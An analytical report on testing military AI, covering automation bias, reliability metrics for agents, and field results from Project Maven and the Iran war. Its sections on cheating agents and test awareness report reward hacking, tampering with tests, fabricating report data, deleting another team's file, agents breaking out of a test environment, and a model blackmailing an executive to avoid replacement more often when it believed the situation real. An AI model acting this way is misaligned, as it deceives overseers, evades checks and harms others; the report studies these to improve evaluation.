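Dropping the missions without AI would halve the cost, but the testers then couldn't say whether the army should buy the detector. They would see crews with the detector succeed on 70 percent of missions by day and 50 percent at night, and might well call it weak at night. But crews without it succeed on only 28 percent of night missions, so night may be when they need it most. The testers would also see jamming cut success from 80 to 40 percent, without learning that jammed crews do almost as well with the detector switched off.

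The testers can choose by lot which missions to jam and let the opposing commander choose the moment. The commander shouldn't choose the missions, because a sensible commander would jam the crews with the detector more often, and the comparison would mix the effect of the AI with the effect of jamming. The testers should also add some flights without a convoy, to measure false reports and keep crews from assuming there is always something to find.

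### Automation bias and miscalibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It can lead to errors of commission, such as accepting the detector's label when it marks an ambulance as a troop lorry, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a lorry in plain view because the detector didn't mark it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the advice is more reliable. Both are forms of miscalibrated trust, in which people rely on the system more or less than its accuracy warrants.

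*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

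In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These are shares of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it. It also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before seeing any advice.

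Kahn and colleagues also report that about 45 percent of rounds in both groups showed algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which people were already right, the advice matched their answer and they had no reason to change it.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Testers should therefore give crews the same briefing on the detector that the army will give later crews, because a more enthusiastic one could change the result.

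Doctors with AI training are also susceptible to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the group given error-free recommendations. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

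A related trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model and again planted three errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interface can evidently change the result even when the advice stays the same, so an army that redesigns the analyst's screen needs to test the analysts again. Neither trial had a group without AI, so the results don't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

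Evidence on whether experts show automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies with stronger effects used paid online workers who had little reason to check the advice. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest.

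In experiments like these, researchers plant errors in a third to a half of cases, far more than a good system would make. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. Analysts might therefore be less alert in real use than in a test with many planted errors. Testers can plant fewer errors, but they then need more missions to get a useful measurement.

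Asking users whether the AI helped is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did.

For the detector, testers could show analysts 100 pictures of ambulances. Suppose the analysts mistake 5 of them for troop lorries without a label, and 35 when the detector labels them all as troop lorries. The wrong label caused the extra 30 errors. The earlier estimate of one strike on an ambulance per 10,000 flights assumed that analysts miss 1 in 20 of the detector's mistakes of this kind. If they miss 7 in 20, as in this test, the estimate rises to seven strikes per 10,000 flights.

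### Civil tests on real people

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. The provider submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test can last up to six months and may be extended by six more. People affected must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The provider must also make sure someone can reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

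Police systems are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for it would prevent the test. The test must then not harm the people concerned, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards.

These rules protect people well but don't ensure that a test is informative. The plan has to describe the test's objectives and method, but Article 60 doesn't require a comparison with the present way of working. A company could test recruitment software for six months without finding out whether it helps recruiters choose better candidates.

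| Test | Main protection | Usual measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military operational test | Safety reviews for troops and the surrounding area | Missions accomplished | Present equipment, if the plan includes it |
| EU real-world test | Consent, a time limit and reversible outputs | The provider's choice | None required |
| Clinical trial | Ethics review and patients' consent | Diagnoses or patients' health | Usually a randomised control group |
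| Supervised road trial | A safety driver who can take over | Crashes and takeovers per mile | Often human crash rates |

Clinical trials usually give the best evidence of benefit, but many studies of diagnostic AI use written cases instead of patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a setting closer to practice, in which the AI gave physicians spoken suggestions during a simulated consultation. It too found signs of overreliance.

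In a road trial, the safety driver protects the public but also hides some of the car's mistakes, because when the driver takes over, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Safety drivers are subject to automation bias as well. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

### Expert crews, scripts and the vendor's engineers

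Programme managers who want a smooth test may send their best crews. Testers can check for this by comparing the crews' experience and training hours with those of the units that will receive the drone.

Scripted scenarios are harder to avoid, because repeating a scenario makes results comparable. But if the convoy always takes the same road at nine o'clock, the crews will learn to look there. Varying the routes and times within set limits keeps the results mostly comparable. A script can also make a system look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five LLMs judging how urgently patients needed care scored about six points higher on natural patient messages than on exam-style questions.

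The manufacturer's engineers may want to attend in case something breaks. DoD Instruction 5000.98 allows the contractor's staff to take part only in the ways planned for real missions. If the army will send an engineer with every drone unit, an engineer can also help in the test. Otherwise, testers should log any help and count a mission that depended on it as a failure. Suppose 8 of the 48 successes with AI came only after an engineer restarted the software. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate with AI from 60 to 50 percent and the gain from 19 points to about 9. The 95 percent interval for the gain then runs from −7 to 24 points, so the test no longer shows that the detector helps.

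## Testing general-purpose models and AI agents

The vehicle detector does one job, so testers can list the conditions it must work in, collect pictures of them and count its mistakes. If the drone unit's headquarters also had a large language model, officers might ask it in one morning to summarise patrol reports, translate a letter from a mayor, repair a spreadsheet and suggest where a convoy is heading. Nobody would have written a requirement for any of these tasks, and no tester could list every request the officers might type. The American and NATO principles promise testing within "explicit, well-defined" uses, which such a model doesn't have.

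### What the American manual leaves out

Paragraph 1.1.b of the US Department of Defense's DoD Manual 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI (programs that produce text, pictures or code) and "other advanced types of AI". The exclusion covers today's leading language models on two grounds, because they generate text and their developers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

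The exclusion is not complete. Test plans must account for hallucinations, which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and a vehicle detector generates no such content. The glossary also expands the reliable principle to say that systems should produce "consistent and accurate outputs" and recover quickly from interruptions. A tester can check a language model for consistency without first defining its use.

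Leaving generative AI out was more honest than applying a procedure that doesn't fit. But the exclusion doesn't stop anyone from fielding a language model, and the department now aims to deploy new models within 30 days, which leaves little time to develop a way to test them. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 ties approval to an operational design domain, which for a chatbot would have to describe requests instead of weather and terrain.

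### Certify the use, restrict the tools or test the model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Suppose the headquarters wants an agent to read the alerts that analysts have confirmed, look up the known positions of ambulances, write a convoy report and send it to the artillery.

Under use-by-use certification, an authority approves one version of the model, with stated instructions and tools, for this task only. This fits the current principles, and testers can derive thresholds from the harm a wrong report could do. The drawback is the amount of work. If the headquarters has 40 uses and each needs 299 runs without a failure, the testers need 11,960 runs. Grading them at ten minutes each would take one person about a year, and much of the work has to be repeated when the supplier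 replaces the model.

Restricting a general model's inputs and tools makes it behave more like a narrow system. The agent could receive alerts only as a form with fixed fields, read the position database without being able to change it, and save reports as drafts for an officer to send. Engineers can verify these limits with conventional tests, such as trying to write to the database from the agent's account. Fixed fields also make it harder for an opponent to hide instructions in a document the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. However, restrictions limit what an agent can damage without reducing how often it is wrong. If the draft puts an ambulance in the wrong place and the officer sends it, the artillery receives an incorrect report even though every restriction worked. A tool that lets the agent run its own code also undoes many of the restrictions.

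Testers can instead measure general properties of the model, such as its consistency and its robustness to reworded prompts. The same tests then work for every buyer, and testers can start them before anyone has chosen a use for the model. However, results on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

The best approach is probably to use general tests to rule out unsuitable models, restrictions to limit the damage, and expensive certification only for tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone. Translating the mayor's letter, for example, doesn't need 299 runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. They note that programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their errors because a person reviews the code. But the experiments on automation bias suggest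 that these reviews catch fewer errors than one would hope.

### One score and eight reports

An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of runs will complete eight independent runs in a row only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If the headquarters uses it to file eight convoy reports a day, it should expect at least one bad report on more than half of days.

The average also doesn't show how the failures are spread. Suppose one agent fails at random in a tenth of its runs. Another fails on every report of a river crossing, a tenth of the total, and succeeds on all the others. Both score 90 percent. Officers can use the second agent if they write the river-crossing reports themselves, but they have to check every report from the first.

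Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of successful runs on a task, its consistency is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The agent that fails at random gets 0.64 and the one that fails only at rivers gets 1. An agent that always fails also gets 1, so the figure means little without the success rate beside it. Small numbers of runs inflate it too. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it will score about 0.2 on average.

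Suppliers often quote pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Buyers usually need pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds half the time, pass@5 is 97 percent and pass^5 is 3 percent. Pass@*k* is a fair measure when something can pick out the successful attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics, but it is misleading when every attempt is used unchecked, such as when an agent's output goes directly to artillery.

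Some testers now report the stricter measure. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* counts an office task as reliably solved only if all five runs succeed. On this vendor's benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reliably solved 57.8 percent of tasks and its older Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.1 percent. These scores are less bad than they seem, because an agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each run of every task would score about 59 percent.

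Runs differ partly because language models normally choose each word with some randomness. Rabanser and colleagues set that randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it, but the results still varied. Small rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the server is, can change one word and then everything after it.

### Measuring more than success

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. GAIA has 165 research questions that require searching the web, reading files and doing calculations. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

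| Property | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of every task | Low in all models; small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Five rewordings of every task, faults in the tools, changed data formats | Little trouble with faults or formats; large differences between models in sensitivity to wording |
| Predictability | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Newer models are better calibrated, but on GAIA no better at telling their successes from their failures |
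| Severity of failure | Another language model looks for broken rules and grades the harm | Fewer violations in newer models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. The improvement in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. This difference suggests that an agent's reliability depends partly on the task, which weakens the case for testing general properties once for all users. An army would do better to apply the method to its own work. For example, testing thirty typical convoy reports, with five repeats and five rewordings of each, would take 300 runs.

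The newest models in the study date from April and May 2026. The leading models have changed since then, so the ranking is out of date, and the slow trend may be too.

The good result on faults is weaker than it looks. The test program disrupted 20 percent of the agent's calls to its tools, but it then retried each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30 percent chance of success on the first retry, 50 percent on the second and 70 percent on the third, so only about 2 percent of calls ended in an error that the agent had to handle. A test of a headquarters agent that works over a jammed radio link should disrupt far more calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the disturbances that agents meet in practice.

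The results on predictability separate an agent's calibration from its ability to give lower confidence when it is wrong. Suppliers tend to treat these as the same ability. An agent that succeeds on 80 tasks in 100 and reports 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives an officer no way to tell which 20 reports to check.

To account for severity, the paper multiplies the share of runs with a violation by the average harm, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a grave one as 1, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent with a grave violation in 1 percent of runs and one with minor violations in 4 percent both score 0.99, though a commander would not treat them as equal. The paper also reports frequency and severity separately and keeps safety out of the overall score, because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*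 (2026), a review, describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic. It adds two properties for systems that act on the world, recoverability and governability. To test these in the headquarters agent, testers could check whether staff can withdraw a report it has sent and stop it halfway through a task.

### Benchmark rank and usable work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the grading criteria on average.

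In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) consider a score of 65 percent a failure because a manager would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision, and because the criteria a model meets may be the easy ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty answers as a key finding about the models it was studying, which a person skimming the report could easily have believed.

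Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard. The results also contrasted more clearly with benchmarks than before. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, but on the hand-graded work Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 65 percent.

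Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and the selection makes models look somewhat worse than they are because it leaves out tasks they have mastered. Epoch removed a basic charting task, for example, after Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably most of the time. The removal is also a small example of use-by-use certification, since Epoch now partly automates that charting.

A larger test of paid work, the Remote Labor Index, supports the same conclusion. Human judges compare an agent's work on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, with a professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. Toloka's benchmark ranks these models in the same order but gives them scores of roughly 46 to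 58 percent. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to how much of the work a buyer could use.

### Agents that cheat

A test score can also be too high because the agent found a way to pass without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST traces it to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn an unintended solution that earns a high reward unless developers design the training tasks carefully. If the test of the headquarters agent accepts any report with every field filled in, the agent may invent a convoy's position when it can't find one. If it passes 90 of 100 runs but invents a position in 8 of those 90, its real success rate is 82 percent.

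The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
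| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least but did clearly worse than Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work, so a buyer who looked at only one of these results might choose the wrong model. Averages can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A rate of 0.8 percent could come from an agent that cheats in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario resembles convoy reports, the army needs to know the 20 percent rate.

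Some of the behaviour would cause damage in real use. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

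Telling agents not to cheat is not enough to prevent it. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models on a simple programming task under 24 kinds of pressure. When the task was impossible, the agents often tampered with the tests, even where their instructions prohibited it, and often admitted it in writing. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and checks its published capability tests by hand. Testers of the headquarters agent would likewise have to read the steps it took to produce a report, at least for a random sample of successes, and count any cheating as a failure.

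Cheating can also spread between agents, which undermines the assumption that runs are independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Three hundred successful runs by isolated agents are therefore weak evidence of how 300 agents sharing a message board will behave. Testers should connect the agents as the army will, and treat each network as one trial when they calculate confidence.

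### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Tests often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a temptation placed where the agent is bound to find it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

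A model's ability to recognise a test matters if the model behaves differently when it does. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because something else in those runs may have influenced both the belief and the behaviour. Both measurements are also of models from 2025. Newer models are probably better at spotting a test, though testers may have become better at disguising one.

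Tests can underestimate how often an agent breaks rules if it behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose the headquarters agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of runs when it takes the situation for a test and in 8 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real work for a test, the testers will measure a violation rate of 1.7 percent, but the rate in the army's real work will be 7.3 percent. More runs would only make the 1.7 percent estimate more precise. The problem resembles distribution shift, except that the difference between test and use is the fact that the agent is being tested, which testers can disguise but not remove.

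Several remedies help in part:

- Testers can build tasks from the unit's own records, with the real abbreviations, spelling mistakes and missing fields, and slip them into ordinary work unannounced. They have to intercept the reports before anyone acts on them, and an agent may notice that nothing ever happens.
- They can ask a model to tell the test tasks from real ones. If it does little better than chance, the disguise is probably good enough for that model.
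- They can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test and report those runs separately. An agent may recognise a test without writing so.
- Developers who can see inside a model can weaken the internal pattern that goes with recognising a test, then run the test again. An army that rents a model over the internet can't do this.

Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that they stay out of training data, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar task as artificial. A stronger safeguard is to limit the agent's tools so that a higher violation rate in service than in testing would be tolerable.

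### Current NIST guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, has begun to fill part of the gap for civil users, and military testers could also use its methods. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guide covers automated tests that give a language model or agent a set of tasks and score the results. Its practices are voluntary and fall into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that such tests can't meet every objective, but considers them useful where time, expertise or money is short.

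The draft concentrates on capability. In a comment, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective, since its risk framework treats "valid and reliable" as the base for all other qualities. That seems right, particularly for agents, because a capability score shows only whether an agent can do a task, and the buyer wants to know whether it will do it reliably.

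A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, applies a family of statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate how accurate each would be on similar questions outside the benchmark. The number of trials a tester can claim depends on whether the result is meant to cover only the tested tasks or similar new ones as well. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks ten times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for frames from the same flight, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. The repeats are valuable evidence if the headquarters will use the agent only for those 100 tasks, but if it wants to know how the agent will do on next month's tasks, it should spend the effort on testing new ones. NIST's method also separates hard questions from easy ones, which shows whether a low score comes from a few items that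 every model fails.

NIST has also started a programme called AITE that tests models on data their developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it begins with models that interpret both pictures and text. The American military manual also calls for an independent test dataset, but it excludes this kind of model.

There is less guidance on testing agents. A best-practice document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent tests because they involve further questions, such as how to configure the tools and the closed environment. The document refers testers to AI 800-2, a protocol from the evaluator METR, and work by Rabanser and colleagues.

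## How field results compare with test results

A test result predicts how a system will perform in service. Checking that prediction requires a field result for the same system, measured the same way, but few organisations publish both. Where both exist, the field result is often lower, though part of the difference may not be due to the system.

### Dividing a gap into causes

Suppose the vehicle detector finds 95 percent of vehicles in clear weather and 70 percent in fog. In the test, 90 percent of the vehicles were in clear weather, so it scored 92.5 percent. On operations, half of the vehicles are in fog. If the detector did as well in each kind of weather as it did in the test, it would score 82.5 percent, but the drone units find only 75 percent. Of the 17.5 percentage points lost, 10 come from the change in the mix of weather and 7.5 from other causes.

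To trace those 7.5 points, testers can count the vehicles that survive each step between the camera and the analyst's report. The figures below are invented:

| What the testers measure | Vehicles found | Points lost | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 92.5% | | |
| Test score recalculated for the field's weather | 82.5% | 10 | Mix of conditions |
| Original model, run in the laboratory on recordings from the field | 80% | 2.5 | Opponents' nets, unfamiliar vehicles |
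| Detector on the drone, from its log | 78% | 2 | Integration, such as a compressed model or late frames |
| Alerts that reach the analyst's screen | 77% | 1 | Stale data, here an old map that makes the software discard vehicles on a new road |
| Vehicles the analyst reports | 75% | 2 | Users |

This comparison requires records of the weather, the video and the vehicles' actual locations. Small samples also make the result less precise. If the 75 percent comes from 200 vehicles, its 95 percent interval runs from 68 to 81 percent, so the part that the weather doesn't explain could be anywhere from 2 to 14 points.

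The split also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the field rates are 90 percent in clear weather and 60 percent in fog. Applying these rates to the test's mix of weather gives 87 percent, which attributes 12 points of the gap to the mix and 5.5 to the lower rates. Both calculations are correct, but a supplier who would rather blame the weather will choose the one that attributes 12 points to it.

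### Claims of success in the Iran war

The largest recent use of military AI is in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen and recommends targets and weapons.

The Pentagon's chief AI officer cited the war to Congress as proof that the system works. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". It adds that the question "is not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users.

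His evidence consists of targets struck, time saved and the number of users. The statement contains no figures for how many targets the software identified correctly, how many strikes hit civilians, or how either compares with earlier wars. At 13,000 targets, an error rate of 1 percent would mean 130 wrong strikes, and the published evidence can't rule out a rate ten times lower or higher.

Counting targets is also a weak measure of effectiveness. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that by July the head of US Central Command, which runs the war, had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Even so, former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. A detector can be reliable even if the plan it supports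 fails, so a claim that a system has proved itself in war needs some evidence about how the war is going.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children, and other counts range from 157 to more than 170. Livingstone reported in Air Force Times in March that the school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

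Most of the rest comes from officials who spoke to the press, usually anonymously. The New York Times (2026) reported that the internal inquiry's main finding was that the United States was responsible. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, gives the fullest account of the causes. An intelligence analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed and recorded the change in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command later relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN of repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

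Accounts seem to disagree about AI's role in the Iran school strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from old information. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true, since software that recommends a site based on an outdated record may be working as designed.

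Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude. According to a June 2026 report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and he said that a human makes the final decision.

If the officials are right, some users expected Maven to catch stale data, but its maker did not consider that its job. No test of image recognition would have revealed this mismatch. Testers could have found it by planting outdated records in an exercise, say 20 among 1,000, and counting how many the software flagged, how many the officers caught and how many reached the strike list. Testers have less need than lawyers to decide whether the AI or the humans were to blame, because an operational test scores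 the two together.

### Project Maven's image recognition

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The accuracy figures that journalists have published are for this older task.

Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Maven would have failed a requirement based on the human analysts' performance. But these percentages could measure either the share of objects found or the share of alerts that were correct, and the reports don't give the sample.

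Moving to a new place reduced performance as much as bad weather did. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. These are examples of distribution shift, and the drop in success rate is too large to be due to chance.

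The team responded by collecting new pictures and retraining its models. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said staff asked cloud companies for better algorithms and had models retrained overnight on the column of tanks outside Kyiv. The changes worked well enough for American officers to pass Ukraine a record 267 possible targets in one day, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), which takes the figure from Manson's book. Yet long afterwards Maven still made ten false detections per square kilometre. Over 100 square kilometres that is 1,000 false alerts, and an analyst who needs 30 seconds for each would spend more than eight hours on them.

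Maven's early field results were mixed. In its first trial, at an undisclosed site in the Middle East, its accuracy rose from about 60 to about 80 percent in just over a week of software updates, according to UAS Vision. Kraus recounts that during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In another video, Maven took less than a second to detect a shepherd whom an analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice. But Kraus also reports that in Somalia, in the same early period, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

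All these figures are at least two years old, and today's models are probably much better. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven an official programme and ordered the armed forces to adopt it by September, but it did not publish newer figures.

### Confident and wrong

A model's own confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy outside its training data, as an experimental US Air Force program showed. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said developers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then switched to one that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent.

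Simpson was describing a test with different data, not combat, although later accounts, including the one in Air Force Times, place this failure in "real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the fall. A factorial test would have shown that. Simpson blamed the training data and not the algorithm, which is fair but incomplete, because an officer who sees "90 percent" on a screen cannot know that the training data were wrong.

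### Autonomous drones and boats

Most of the published evidence on weapons that steer themselves to a target consists of estimates from people who build or study them. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the strike to a human operator. He considers autonomy effective in large offensives against targets that are not hidden.

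A narrower kind of autonomy seems to have done much better. Bondar (2025) estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The operator still picks the target, and the software flies the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise cut the link. This estimate doesn't conflict with the previous one, because following a vehicle that a person has already marked is much easier than finding one under a net.

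American trials have gone less smoothly. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the attack drones she investigated. Algorithms trained on pictures of Chinese ships could sometimes recognise a destroyer, and developers demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. Fitting the software to many different drones (integration, in the table above) was harder and was a large part of the problem. The algorithms also arrived late.

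Manson also describes a test in which a boat under tow accidentally switched to autonomous mode. The boat capsized the one towing it and headed for the towing boat's captain, who was in the water. The team stopped the trial and wrote new safety procedures. A test of how well the system recognised ships would not have revealed that fault.

### Weapons without AI

These results look less exceptional when compared with those of conventional weapons. A 2015 National Academies review reported that, of 52 major American systems evaluated between 2006 and 2011, half missed their reliability threshold and 30 percent were judged unsuitable. The Defense Department cancelled none of them. Only a third of the most expensive Army systems tested between 1997 and 2006 met their requirements. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, later found that about half of the systems under oversight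 met theirs, and that this share had changed little over time.

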